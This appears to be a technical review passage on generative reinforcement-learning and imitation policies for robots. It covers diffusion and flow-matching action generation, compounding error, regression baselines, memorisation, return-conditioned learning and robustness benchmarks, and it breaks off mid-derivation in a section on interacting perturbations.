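# Robustness and interpretability of reinforcement learning policies built on generative models

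## Generative models as policies, planners and world models

A policy is the learned rule that an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, uses to choose its next action from what it observes. A generative policy samples its actions from a learned probability distribution, usually in several steps, using much the same methods as image and text generators. Robots already use such policies to fold laundry, clear tables and assemble boxes. Anyone who wants to rely on a generative policy needs to know whether it keeps working when conditions change (its robustness) and what inside it produces its behaviour (its interpretability).

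### The decision problem and three ways to learn it

The usual vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, and Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning*, lay it out as a loop. At each time step the environment is in some state, meaning everything about it that bears on what happens next. The agent often receives only an observation, which is partial: a camera image shows the shape of a cup but leaves its weight uncertain. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and a reward arrives, a number that scores the step. The return is the sum of the rewards over the whole attempt, with later rewards counting for less:

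r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

A policy π(a | o) assigns a probability to each action a given the observation o. Reinforcement learning aims to find a policy with the highest expected return. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in that rollout.

In behaviour cloning, a person operates the robot while the system records pairs of observation and action, and supervised learning then fits a policy that reproduces the recorded action for each observation, without using rewards. In online reinforcement learning, the policy acts for itself, and training makes actions followed by higher returns more likely. Offline reinforcement learning also uses rewards, but it learns only from logged data produced by people or earlier policies. It can favour the better parts of a log of mixed quality, but it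 cannot try actions that are missing from the log.

The methods can also be combined. Reinforcement learning fine-tuning starts from a policy that already works to some degree, often a behaviour-cloned one, and trains it further on reward from its own attempts. A cloned policy has training data only from situations its demonstrators reached, while online training also covers situations caused by the policy's own mistakes, so a finding about one may not apply to the other.

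### Four ways to generate an action

A generative model is fitted to examples so that it can produce new samples resembling them. It becomes a policy when it is conditioned on the observation and its samples are used as actions. A regression policy instead outputs a single predicted action. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that regression with squared error favours the mean of the demonstrated actions. If half the demonstrators steered left around an obstacle and half steered right, the mean action leads straight into it. A generative policy can represent both options and pick one, though how far this ability explains the success of such policies is disputed.

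Most current robot policies predict an action chunk, a short sequence of actions, all at once. They may execute only the first part of the chunk before taking a new observation.

**Autoregressive tokens.** The policy divides the range of each action coordinate into bins and treats each bin as a token, like a word in a vocabulary. A transformer then generates the tokens one after another, each conditioned on those before it:

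p(α₁, …, α_N | c) = p(α₁ | c) · p(α₂ | α₁, c) · … · p(α_N | α₁, …, α_N₋₁, c),

where c stands for the encoded observation and instruction. RT-2 and OpenVLA, two robot policies trained by imitation, encode six numbers for the displacement of the robot's hand and one for its gripper in this way. A chunk of H actions with d coordinates needs H × d tokens unless some compression shortens the sequence, and generation takes longer as the chunk grows.

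When a policy is trained as a **variational autoencoder**, an encoder network compresses a demonstrated chunk into a short vector, the latent variable, and a decoder reconstructs the chunk from that vector and the observation. A penalty keeps the vectors close to a fixed, simple distribution. At run time there is no demonstration to encode, so the policy takes a vector from the simple distribution and decodes it in a single pass. ACT, a widely used imitation policy, always takes the mean of that distribution, as Gao and colleagues note, so it does not sample from the variation between demonstrators that it modelled in training.

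**Diffusion.** Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, adapted the method behind image generators to robot actions, with behaviour cloning as the training. One takes a demonstrated action sequence, adds random noise at a randomly chosen level k, and trains a network ε to predict the noise from the corrupted sequence, the observation O and k. To act, the policy starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a portion of the noise it predicts:

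Aₖ₋₁ = α(Aₖ − c·ε(O, Aₖ, k) + fresh noise),

where α and c are preset numbers that vary with k. After the last step, A₀ is the action sequence. Both the starting noise and the fresh noise influence whether the result goes left or right around the obstacle. Chi and colleagues trained with 100 noise levels but needed only 10 denoising steps on their robots, which took about 0.1 seconds on a desktop graphics card.

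**Flow matching.** Here the network predicts a velocity, the direction and speed at which to move a noisy sample so that it ends up as a plausible action. Let x₀ be random noise, x₁ a demonstrated action, and τ a clock that runs from 0 to 1 (this is time inside the generator, unrelated to the steps of the task). Training mixes the two along a straight line,

x(τ) = (1 − τ)x₀ + τx₁,

and minimises the average over noise, demonstrations and τ of

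‖v(x(τ), τ, o) − (x₁ − x₀)‖².

This is the simplest form of the objective in Lipman, Havasi and colleagues (2024), in *Flow Matching Guide and Code*, with the observation o added as an input. Sampling starts from noise at τ = 0 and adds up small moves of size δ:

x(τ + δ) = x(τ) + δ · v(x(τ), τ, o).

Many pairs of noise and action pass through the same point x with different velocities, so the network can only learn their average there. Lipman, Chen and colleagues (2022) proved in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* that following this average velocity still carries the noise distribution onto the data distribution, and that training on individual pairs gives the same gradients as training on the average.

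In a one-dimensional example, the action is a single steering number, and for one observation half the demonstrated actions are −1 (left) and half are +1 (right). For standard Gaussian noise, the ideal velocity has a closed form, v = (m − x)/(1 − τ), where m = tanh(τx/(1 − τ)²) is the average of the demonstrated actions, weighted by how likely each is given the current x. Sampling starts from a noise value of 0.8 and takes two steps of size 0.5.

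| τ | x | Weighted average m | Velocity v | x after the step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 | −0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.66 |

At τ = 0 the sample is pure noise and carries no information about left or right, so the first move is toward the useless average of 0. By τ = 0.5 a positive x is evidence for "right", so the second move goes right. By symmetry, a start at −0.8 ends at −0.66. Two steps are too coarse for either result to match a demonstrated action exactly, but ten steps from 0.8 reach 1.00. The best squared-error regression policy would output 0 every time.

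(Readers who compare papers will meet the target with its sign reversed, as noise minus action. That is correct when the clock runs from data to noise, as in Gao and colleagues' version. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, print the reversed target together with a sampling rule that runs from noise to data, and the two do not fit together as written.)

Diffusion and flow matching are closely related. With Gaussian noise and straight-line mixing of data and noise, simple algebra converts a noise prediction into a velocity prediction. The methods differ mainly in noise schedule, loss weighting and sampling rule.

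### Actions, trajectories or the environment

All four mechanisms can generate things other than actions. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Models in Decision Making*, organise the possible roles around one formula. The probability of a trajectory, given that it is a good one, is proportional to

p(first state) × ∏ [ π(action | state) × p(next state | state, action) ] × exp(return),

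with the product running over the time steps. A generative model that takes the place of π is a policy. One that takes the place of p(next state | state, action) is a world model. A planner samples whole trajectories, future states and actions together, and steers the sampling towards high return; Diffuser, an early diffusion planner, refines a rough trajectory into a smooth one in this manner. A generative model can also score trajectories that something else has proposed. The type of network does not settle the role, since transformers serve as policies in one system and as world models in another.

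Diffusion Policy and Diffuser show the difference between acting and planning. Diffuser models states and actions jointly, so each plan includes a forecast of what the environment will do. In Diffusion Policy, Chi and colleagues dropped the forecast and modelled only actions given observations, which made generation faster and, they report, the actions more accurate. However, such a policy contains no explicit prediction to compare with what then happens.

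*World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model as a learned predictor of the next state, observation and reward, given the current state and action. World models have two main uses in control. The first is training a policy. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) showed that an agent could learn entirely inside simulations generated by such a model, and the resulting policy need not be generative. The second is planning at run time, where the system proposes many action sequences, predicts the outcome of each, carries out the beginning of the best one and then plans again from a new observation. In either use, an error in the world model can make a bad action look good.

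### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Its backbone is a vision-language model pretrained on images and text from the internet, and another part turns the backbone's output into actions. In RT-2 and OpenVLA, the backbone's own transformer fills this role by generating action tokens. The π0 model of Black and colleagues adds a separate "action expert" that generates actions by flow matching.

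π0's backbone, PaliGemma, has 3 billion parameters, and the action expert has 300 million. At each decision, π0 receives two or three camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles. It then generates a chunk of 50 actions, which covers one second of movement at its highest control rate. Generating each chunk takes ten sampling steps. The images and the instruction stay the same during those steps, so the system processes them once and reruns only the action expert.

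Black and colleagues trained π0 by imitation alone, on about 10,000 hours of demonstrations from seven robot configurations and 68 tasks, plus a public collection of robot data. In *The Duality of Generative AI and Reinforcement Learning in Robotics*, Moroncelli, Soni and colleagues (2024) write that generative robot policies are usually trained by pure imitation, and that reinforcement learning can be used to pretrain them, fine-tune them or distil them into other policies.

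The reasons are mostly practical. Every recorded time step of a demonstration provides a target for supervised learning, whereas reinforcement learning needs repeated attempts, a way to judge each one, and a way to reset the scene afterwards. Grasping from a bin suits reinforcement learning well because comparing images from before and after shows whether an object is gone, and dropping the object back resets the scene. Success is harder to check in a task like washing a cup. Even for grasping, the QT-Opt project collected over 580,000 attempts in roughly 800 robot-hours, as Gao and colleagues recount.

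An untrained or weak policy also earns very little reward to learn from. When the data-collection system AutoRT ran RT-2 in unfamiliar places, fewer than 5% of its attempts succeeded, compared with 82% for people operating the robots remotely. Developers first train the policy by imitation until some attempts succeed, then start reinforcement learning from there if they use it. Policies that sample in several steps also need reinforcement learning methods adapted to them.

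### Distribution shift and compounding error

Distribution shift is any difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those it encounters. New lighting, a moved camera or an unfamiliar cup can cause it, and so can the policy's own errors. When a small error puts a robot's hand slightly off the demonstrated path, the next observation differs slightly from the training data, and the next action is likely to be somewhat worse.

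How quickly a policy drifts from its demonstrations depends on whether the environment and the policy together shrink or magnify a deviation. Suppose each step multiplies the existing deviation by g and adds a fresh error of 1 millimetre. With g = 0.9, the deviation levels off just below 10 millimetres, however long the task. With g = 1 it reaches 50 millimetres after 50 steps, and with g = 1.1 it reaches about 1.16 metres. This calculation is optimistic because it holds the fresh error at 1 millimetre even far from anything in the demonstrations.

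Theory supports the pessimistic case for robots in particular. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in some control problems with continuous actions and possibly unstable dynamics, the error of any behaviour-cloning method grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though the policy fits the demonstrations well. Longer demonstrations do not remove the effect. These are worst-case results about constructed problems, and a robot that moves slowly and corrects itself may be far from the worst case. Errors seem to compound less when states and actions come from a finite set, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites work in which changing the training loss may be enough to remove the extra error on long tasks. For continuous control, the paper instead proposes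 action chunking and more varied data.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced DAgger, an early method for correcting a policy's mistakes through its training data. The learner acts, the expert supplies the right action for each state the learner reached, and training continues on the enlarged dataset. Black and colleagues give a related reason for training π0 on broad data of uneven quality before the carefully chosen demonstrations. Polished demonstrations contain few mistakes, so they offer few examples of recovering from one.

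### Robustness and interpretability

Gao and colleagues define robustness as maintaining task performance under disturbances and changes. Testing a claim of robustness requires specifying the change and the measure of performance. For example, they report that rewording the instructions in one simulated benchmark reduced the success rate of a VLA called Discrete Diffusion VLA by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 8.0 points for a policy that generated its action tokens in parallel. Both policies learned by imitation. The result is evidence of robustness to rewording, but it does not show how either policy would perform if the camera were moved.

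Interpretability here means the degree to which people can correctly explain what produces a policy's behaviour. For example, the VLA π0.5 writes out a subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate", before it generates a chunk of actions. Anyone can read those words, but only an experiment can show whether they, or something else in the network, determined the movement.

Robustness and interpretability do not imply each other. A policy that steers by a painted line on the floor may be fully understood and still fail when the line wears off. Another policy may succeed under every change its developers try, but if nobody knows what it relies on, there is little basis for predicting how it will respond to other changes.

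## Choosing the form of the policy

Researchers usually choose a generative policy to avoid the averaging problem from the previous section. When half the experts steer past an obstacle at −1 and half at +1, always choosing +1 gives an average squared error of 2, while always choosing 0 gives 1, so a policy trained by regression chooses 0 and steers into the obstacle. This explanation is still standard. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates it with a drone that learns from logged data, and the survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) gives it as the reason for using generative policies in robots.

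The arithmetic is right, but it matters in practice only if the training data pair similar observations with clearly different actions. Researchers call such data multimodal, and each separate cluster of valid actions is a mode. (The word has nothing to do here with combining images and text.)

### Regression with the same network

In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) compared flow matching with regression on 28 behaviour-cloning benchmarks, where every policy learned by imitation alone. The inputs ranged from exact object positions to camera images, point clouds and written instructions. Earlier comparisons had tended to use the newer network designs only for the generative policy. Pan and colleagues trained the regression policy in the same networks, replacing the flow policy's noise and time inputs with zeros.

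With the same network, flow beat regression by more than 5% on only a handful of tasks, all of which demanded high precision, like Tool-Hang, which includes a tight insertion. There was no substantial gap on Push-T, which researchers often cite as multimodal because the robot can sometimes go round either side as it pushes a T-shaped block to a target. The network often mattered more than the training method. On Tool-Hang, the best regression checkpoint succeeded in 31% of rollouts with one transformer and 73% with a U-Net, a convolutional network borrowed from image generation. Flow's success rate ranged from 73% to 89% across the same networks.

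If a flow policy has learned separate modes, averaging its samples should ruin its performance, because the average can fall between modes, as 0 falls between −1 and +1. Pan and colleagues ran the policy in three ways: with the starting noise fixed at zero, with random noise, and with the mean of 64 sampled actions at each decision.

| Task | Zero noise | Random noise | Mean of 64 samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
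| Push-T | 97% | 97% | 95% |
| Kitchen | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Tool-Hang | 78% | 80% | 76% |

Averaging cost at most four percentage points, so these policies were not choosing between well-separated actions.

In a further test, Pan and colleagues removed the variation from the Tool-Hang demonstrations by replacing the human demonstrator with a trained flow policy that always started from zero noise, so that the same observation always led to the same action. Flow succeeded in 78% of rollouts and regression in 58% on the original data, compared with 72% and 64% on the deterministic data. Flow still had an advantage when there were no multiple modes to represent, so its advantage must come partly from something else. Pan and colleagues describe the gap as narrowing slightly, but it fell from 20 points to 8, so hidden variation in the human data could explain a good part of the original gap.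 The gap may also have narrowed because a neural network's behaviour is easier for regression to copy than a person's.

A regression policy can still behave in varied ways. In the Kitchen benchmark, experts completed the sub-tasks in different orders, and over 1,000 rollouts the regression policy varied the order about as much as the flow policy did. Small differences between observations were enough to change the order it followed.

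### Two passes in place of a full sampler

Pan and colleagues then looked for the smallest change to regression that would recover flow's advantage. Their minimal iterative policy runs one network π twice. The network takes the observation o, a draft action and a clock value, and training minimises

‖π(o, 0, 0) − a‖² + ‖π(o, 0.9a + 0.1z, 0.9) − a‖²,

averaged over demonstrated actions a and random noise z. The first pass predicts the action from the observation alone, as ordinary regression does. The second learns to recover the demonstrated action from a slightly corrupted copy. At run time there is no noise: the policy computes a draft, multiplies it by 0.9 and passes it through the network again.

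This policy succeeded in 80% of Tool-Hang rollouts. Success fell to 54% without the training noise, and a single pass trained with noise also reached 54%. When the first pass had no training target of its own, success fell to 42%. The noise appears to matter because drafts are imperfect at run time. If the draft in training were always exactly 0.9a, the network could recover a by dividing by 0.9 and would not learn to correct errors. Pan and colleagues also fine-tuned π0 by imitation in all three forms on the long tasks of LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with written instructions. The two-pass version reached 82.2%, flow 81.6% and squared-error regression 78.0%.

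The two-pass policy does not represent a distribution over actions. On the steering data from the start of this section, its ideal first pass outputs 0, and by symmetry its ideal second pass, given a draft of 0, also outputs 0. It would therefore hit the obstacle, as regression does. Its success on the benchmarks is more evidence that these tasks seldom require a choice between modes.

According to Pan and colleagues, the second pass does contribute "manifold adherence", meaning that when the robot has drifted off the demonstrated path, the predicted action still resembles something an expert would do nearby. They measured it by disturbing expert trajectories and computing how much of each predicted action lay outside the space spanned by expert actions at neighbouring states. Flow and the two-pass policy stayed closer to this space than regression did, even though all three predicted held-out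 expert actions about equally well. This fits the earlier account of compounding error, since a policy that makes plausible moves after a mistake has a better chance of recovering. However, the evidence is a correlation on a few tasks, and Pan and colleagues say they know of no mechanism that would make the effect stronger for generative policies.

### Data with more than one right answer

The mean-action test examines a trained policy, whereas Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) examined the demonstrations in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*. They grouped similar observations, clustered the action chunks that followed and counted the clusters. On synthetic data with 2, 4 and 16 modes, the method recovered these numbers almost exactly. On the usual simulated benchmarks, it found hardly more than one mode per observation: 1.01 for Push-T, 1.03 for LIBERO and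 1.23 for Kitchen, with chunks of 30 actions. Regression was competitive on these benchmarks, as Pan and colleagues also found.

Datres and colleagues also built a task in which a surgical robot can grasp tissue in two distinct ways. They estimated 2.27 modes for 30-action chunks and 1.47 for 10-action chunks, since the two grasps take time to diverge. The regression policy averaged the grasps and never succeeded. One latent-variable policy, a relative of the variational autoencoder, learned only one of the grasps but still succeeded in 85% of rollouts. A policy needed to commit to a valid grasp but did not need to learn both. All of these policies learned by imitation.

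A generative policy can still lose modes during training. In a variational autoencoder, the latent vector has to encode which alternative the demonstrator took, which requires log₂ K bits for K equally common alternatives. The penalty that keeps the latent vectors close to a simple distribution also limits how much they can encode. Datres and colleagues prove that this limit shrinks in proportion to 1/β, where β is the weight on the penalty, and conclude that ACT's default of β = 10 probably yields a policy with a single mode.

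Diffusion and flow policies turn noise into actions continuously, so some noise values between those that lead left and those that lead right must lead to neither. With the ideal velocity from the steering example in the previous section, two sampling steps turn a noise value x into the action tanh(x). If the obstacle extends from −0.5 to 0.5, about 42% of samples hit it. Ten steps cut this to well under one in a thousand, but only because the ideal sampler magnifies differences around x = 0 more than 4,000-fold. A trained network may be much smoother. Datres and colleagues prove that a smooth sampler cannot give substantial probability to many well-separated modes, and regularisation that enforces smoothness tightens this limit. On two synthetic navigation tasks with 16 routes each, their generative policies covered nearly all the routes but succeeded in only 37% to 52% of attempts.

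Driving raises the same issue at junctions, where turning left and turning right may both be correct. *Diffusion-2BC* (Machado and Antonelo, 2026) trains a diffusion policy by imitation and adds a regression loss on the shared image encoder. The regression output is used only during training, and the car drives on actions sampled from the diffusion policy. On Claw, a benchmark with several valid actions per observation, the hybrid had 85% less error than regression and 10% less than diffusion alone, so diffusion accounted for most of the improvement. But in simulated towns without a prescribed route, plain diffusion could drive inconsistently even though it can represent both turns.

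### Memorised actions

Trained policies plausibly have few modes because they learn from little data for their size. A typical diffusion policy has over 100 million parameters and learns from 50 to 200 demonstrations. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that such a policy works as a lookup table, finding the training image most like the current one and replaying the actions recorded with it.

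They trained a diffusion policy by imitation on 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup, one for each cup position. To detect copying, they computed

similarity = 1 − (distance to the closest demonstration) / (distance between the two closest demonstrations).

An exact replay of a demonstration scores 1, and a path halfway between two demonstrations scores 0.5. When He and colleagues put the cup between trained positions, the policy closely followed one of the four nearest demonstrations instead of blending them. When they replaced one camera's view with a picture of a cat or a dog, it still smoothly copied a movement from the training set. With unfamiliar images, it tended to copy the same one or two demonstrations. A smooth movement is therefore poor evidence that the policy has recognised the scene.

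An explicit lookup table did about as well as a diffusion policy. He et al. trained an encoder to match camera images and the position of the robot's hand to stored examples, then replayed the actions of the nearest one. Both policies completed the task in every test at the trained positions. The table needed about 0.009 seconds per decision and 45.5 megabytes of memory, while the diffusion policy needed 2.65 seconds and 5.3 gigabytes. The table can also flag an observation that is far from every stored example. It does need a good measure of image similarity, since a cruder table that compared raw pixels completed only 63% of rollouts.

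These results all come from one task with 30 demonstrations, and the similarity score measures copying, not whether the copied action was right. Synthetic experiments suggest that copying depends on how densely the data cover the situations. When He and colleagues trained a large diffusion model on 20 points from a star-shaped curve, it reproduced those points, but with 100,000 points it learned the curve. None of these experiments shows whether a VLA trained on thousands of hours of data still replays actions, or whether it contains memorised internal features, which a later section discusses.

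### Variety for search and further training

One good mode is enough if a policy only has to complete the task. Variety matters more when a system samples several candidate actions at run time and chooses the best, or when the policy is fine-tuned with reinforcement learning, which can only reinforce actions that the policy sometimes tries. If the policy always proposes the same grasp, for example, the candidates differ little and fine-tuning has few alternatives to reinforce.

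Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, trace the lack of variety to how people record demonstrations. The demonstrator could have taken several actions at each moment, but the recording contains only one, and a detailed camera observation almost never repeats exactly. A policy that memorises such data learns one action per observation.

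They tested this on a synthetic imitation task with four equally good modes, first using 1,000 observation–action pairs. When the data had one action for each of 1,000 observations, all of the policy's valid samples at a given training observation fell in a single mode, and drawing 100 samples instead of 10 revealed hardly any more modes. When it had 100 actions for each of 10 observations, the policy spread its samples evenly over all four. The policies memorised their data in both cases, but only the second dataset included alternative actions for the same observation. With 100,000 pairs, recording one action per observation worked just as well because the policy generalised between observations.

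Chew Chia and colleagues applied the idea to a simulated truck-unloading task by querying the demonstrator repeatedly from the same state. In one unfamiliar situation with four possible grasps, ten samples from the resulting policy covered three of them, while ten samples from a conventionally trained policy all used the same one. They report that the extra variety substantially improved results both when choosing the best of several samples and when training further on the policy's own best actions. The method requires a demonstrator that can respond more than once from the same state, such as a motion planner or a person using a simulator that can be reset.

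### Asking for a high return

When a log is of mixed quality, training needs some way to favour its better parts. A return-conditioned policy, which is a form of offline reinforcement learning, does this with supervised learning. The policy learns to predict each logged action from the state and the return that the trajectory went on to earn. At run time, the user asks for a high return. Decision Transformer, the best-known example, is an autoregressive transformer that also takes in the history of the rollout. Each reward received is subtracted from the requested return, so a target of 10 becomes 7 after a reward of 3. *RvS* (2021) describes a wider family of such policies, in which the requested outcome can also be a goal state.

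The trouble is that a high return may be the result of luck. Suppose a gamble pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, a safe option always pays 5, and the log contains each choice equally often. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show that with unlimited data the policy becomes

π(action | state, return) = β(action | state) × P(return | state, action) / P(return | state),

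where β is the behaviour that produced the log (unrelated to the penalty weight above). For a requested return of 10, the probability of gambling is

0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1.

The policy always gambles and earns 1 on average, although it could have earned 5 for certain. It gambles because only gamblers ever received 10, and asking for 10 excludes the nine in ten gamblers who received nothing. More data or a larger network would not correct this; they would only make the policy fit the same choice more closely.

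Asking for 5 would solve this example, but some problems have no request that works. In a case adapted from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, a good action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and a bad action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1, but the log contains the bad action nine times out of ten. When asked for 1, the policy gives the two actions equal weight (0.1 × 0.9 and 0.9 × 0.1), so its average reward is 0.5, compared with 0.9 for always taking the good action, and asking for 0 lowers the average further.

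Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the method finds the best policy when the environment is deterministic after its starting state, the requested return is the best achievable, and the log contains that return. Even then, the number of trajectories it needs may grow exponentially with the length of the task. It also cannot, in general, join the good beginning of one trajectory to the good ending of another, though methods that estimate the value of each state can.

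Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) point out in *You Can't Count on Luck* that the usual offline benchmarks hide the problem because they are nearly deterministic. Real tasks can look random because the agent sees only part of the state. For example, a grasp may succeed because the cup happened to be light. Their method, ESPER, groups trajectories and labels each one with its group's average return. One network assigns the groups and another predicts the next state. Training penalises any grouping that improves this prediction, which removes information about luck. In the gambling example, winning and losing gambles would share a label of 1 and safe choices would get 5, so requesting a return of 5 selects the safe option.

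On three tasks with random outcomes, Paster and colleagues compared their method, ESPER, with a return-conditioned Decision Transformer and CQL, an offline method that learns the value of actions. The best possible average return on each task is 1.0.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against a random opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
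| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Later work also combines the two approaches. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) cites a transformer regularised by Q-values, which estimate the average return that follows an action, including unlucky outcomes as well as lucky ones.

### Making the choice

For imitation, a regression policy with the same network and chunk length as the generative candidate is the sensible starting point. It needs one network pass per decision, while the flow policies of Pan and colleagues need nine. The choice between the two should be based on rollouts, because error on held-out demonstrations did not predict success. If regression falls short only on precise movements, the two-pass policy is worth trying before a full sampler.

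Regression and the two-pass policy are both risky when the same observation can require clearly different actions. Clustering the demonstrated chunks can reveal such cases if the chunks are as long as those the policy will use. Sometimes it is better to supply the missing information. For example, a command to turn left removes the ambiguity at a junction. Otherwise, a generative policy is justified, with enough sampling steps to keep its actions from falling between modes. If the developers plan to search over its samples or fine-tune it on reward, they should also count how many distinct actions it produces for one observation, and record several demonstrated actions per state where they can.

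With only a few dozen demonstrations, a lookup table can compete with a generative policy. New demonstrations should cover the positions in which the robot will work. Return conditioning suits tasks whose outcomes depend almost entirely on the agent's actions. If chance also affects outcomes, the policy needs average returns or learned values instead. Pan and colleagues leave open whether their findings hold under reinforcement learning fine-tuning or large-scale pretraining, so a policy form chosen because it imitates well may need to be compared with the alternatives again once training on reward begins.

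## Testing a policy under changed conditions

Rollouts under the training conditions are a weak test of robustness because a policy that replays memorised movements can score almost perfectly on them. Unless noted otherwise, the policies in this section learned by imitation and were tested in simulation.

### Designing the test

A good robustness test starts with tasks the policy already performs well and keeps the instruction, the objects and the definition of success fixed. It changes one factor at a time, in steps from barely noticeable to severe, and combines factors only after the effect of each alone is clear. Every policy starts from the same set of states at each step, and also in runs with no change. The report gives the success rates before and after each change as well as the drop, because the success rate of a policy that seldom succeeds under the original conditions can fall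 only slightly.

The task must still be possible under the changed conditions. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked this for faults in a robot's hardware. One fault rotated the direction of every movement command. They replayed human demonstrations with the opposite rotation applied, and the replays succeeded about as often as on a robot without the fault, so a controller that knew about the fault could still complete the task. For moved cameras, they checked whether the objects needed for the task stayed in view. In about 5% of the camera episodes, at least one of these objects never appeared in the moved camera's image, so a failure in those episodes is poor evidence against the policy.

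### How many rollouts

Suppose a policy succeeds in 45 of 50 rollouts. The Wilson interval gives a range of true success rates compatible with that result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed rate, n the number of rollouts and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.9 and n = 50, the centre is 0.871 and the half-width 0.085, so the interval runs from 79% to 96%. For a second policy with 42 successes (84%), it runs from 71% to 92%. Overlapping intervals do not by themselves prove that two policies are equally good, but a direct test agrees here: two equally good policies would differ by this much more than a third of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 90% and 84%, one needs about 490 rollouts of each policy.

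The formula assumes independent rollouts. Rollouts of the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so 50 attempts at one task give less information about a policy's general ability than single attempts at 50 tasks. Cui and colleagues had 168,000 rollouts at one severity level. Treating them as independent gave an interval of 76.5% to 76.9%. Treating the task as the independent unit gave an interval of 74.2% to 78.9%, about twelve times as wide.

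Running two policies on identical tasks from identical starting states makes a comparison more sensitive, because tasks that both pass or both fail can be ignored. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) reports such a comparison between a new policy, JAM, and its baseline on 1,506 shared tasks. In the version built on the Ovis-U1 model, JAM alone passed 71 tasks with a changed camera, and the baseline alone passed 9. If the policies were equally good, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a billion. In the version built on another model, Wan, the split was 31 to 28, which is no evidence of a difference.

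None of these intervals accounts for variation between training runs. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of a policy that scored 84.12% and 83.78% over 10,000 rollouts each. They did not claim that the first was reliably better, because they had trained each version only once.

### LIBERO-Plus

Much of the evidence on VLAs comes from variants of LIBERO. The standard benchmark has 40 tasks for a single simulated arm, in four suites called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, apart from small shifts in where the objects start. Many policies now score above 95%.

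In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on these tasks under seven kinds of change. They moved or turned the external camera, altered the arm's starting pose, reworded the instruction, varied the lighting, changed the background textures, blurred the images or added fog to them, and added objects or shifted the target. The table gives success rates in percent for seven of the models.

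| Policy | Standard | Camera | Robot start | Layout | Noise | Language | Background | Light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 31.6 | 19.3 | 26.8 | 25.3 | 4.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 77.1 | 76.7 | 81.5 | 92.4 | 85.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 72.3 | 51.4 | 73.2 | 92.5 | 68.2 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 70.4 | 79.4 | 61.0 | 78.5 | 79.6 |
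| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 70.3 | 75.8 | 63.3 | 67.7 | 73.0 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 34.3 | 25.3 | 71.8 | 80.0 | 59.1 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 76.5 | 73.8 | 80.1 | 90.4 | 87.9 |

Changes to the camera and to the arm's starting pose lowered performance the most. π0's score fell from 94.2% to 15.8% with a changed camera and to 6.6% with a changed starting pose. Fei and colleagues call such changes modest, but that description doesn't fit all the camera changes, which include doubling the camera's distance from the scene.

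OpenVLA-OFT, a regression policy, outperformed π0, a flow-matching policy, under six of the seven changes. The two also differ in backbone and training data, so the table cannot isolate the effect of the policy form. It does show that sampling from a distribution does not automatically make a policy robust. RIPT-VLA, which is OpenVLA-OFT fine-tuned with reinforcement learning, scores within three points of the original in every column.

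The wrist camera explains much of the success under camera changes. It is mounted on the arm, so moving the external camera doesn't change its view. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate under camera changes was 59.7% with the wrist camera and 16.8% without it. When Fei and colleagues blacked out only the external camera, three models that also had a wrist camera still succeeded in 43% to 67% of rollouts. When both views were blacked out, success fell almost to zero.

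The released benchmark sorts 10,030 changed tasks into five difficulty levels by how many of four reference models solved them, from all four at level 1 to none at level 5. Those four models' success therefore falls across the levels by construction. A different model can do much better at level 5, where *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports 53.3% success, compared with 80.4% at level 1. Because the levels don't measure physical severity, they are of little help in judging how far a camera can move before a policy fails.

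### When two changes meet

Real disturbances often arrive together. Let s₀₀ be the success rate with neither of two changes, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with only one of them, and s₁₁ the rate with both. Fei and colleagues give each of the four conditions equal weight and ask how the successes are shared among them. With S as the sum of the four rates, their measure of interaction is

Δ = s₁₁/S − [(s₁₀ + s₁₁)/S] × [(s₀₁ + s₁₁)/S].

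This is the covariance of the two changes among successful rollouts. Multiplying it out gives a simpler form:

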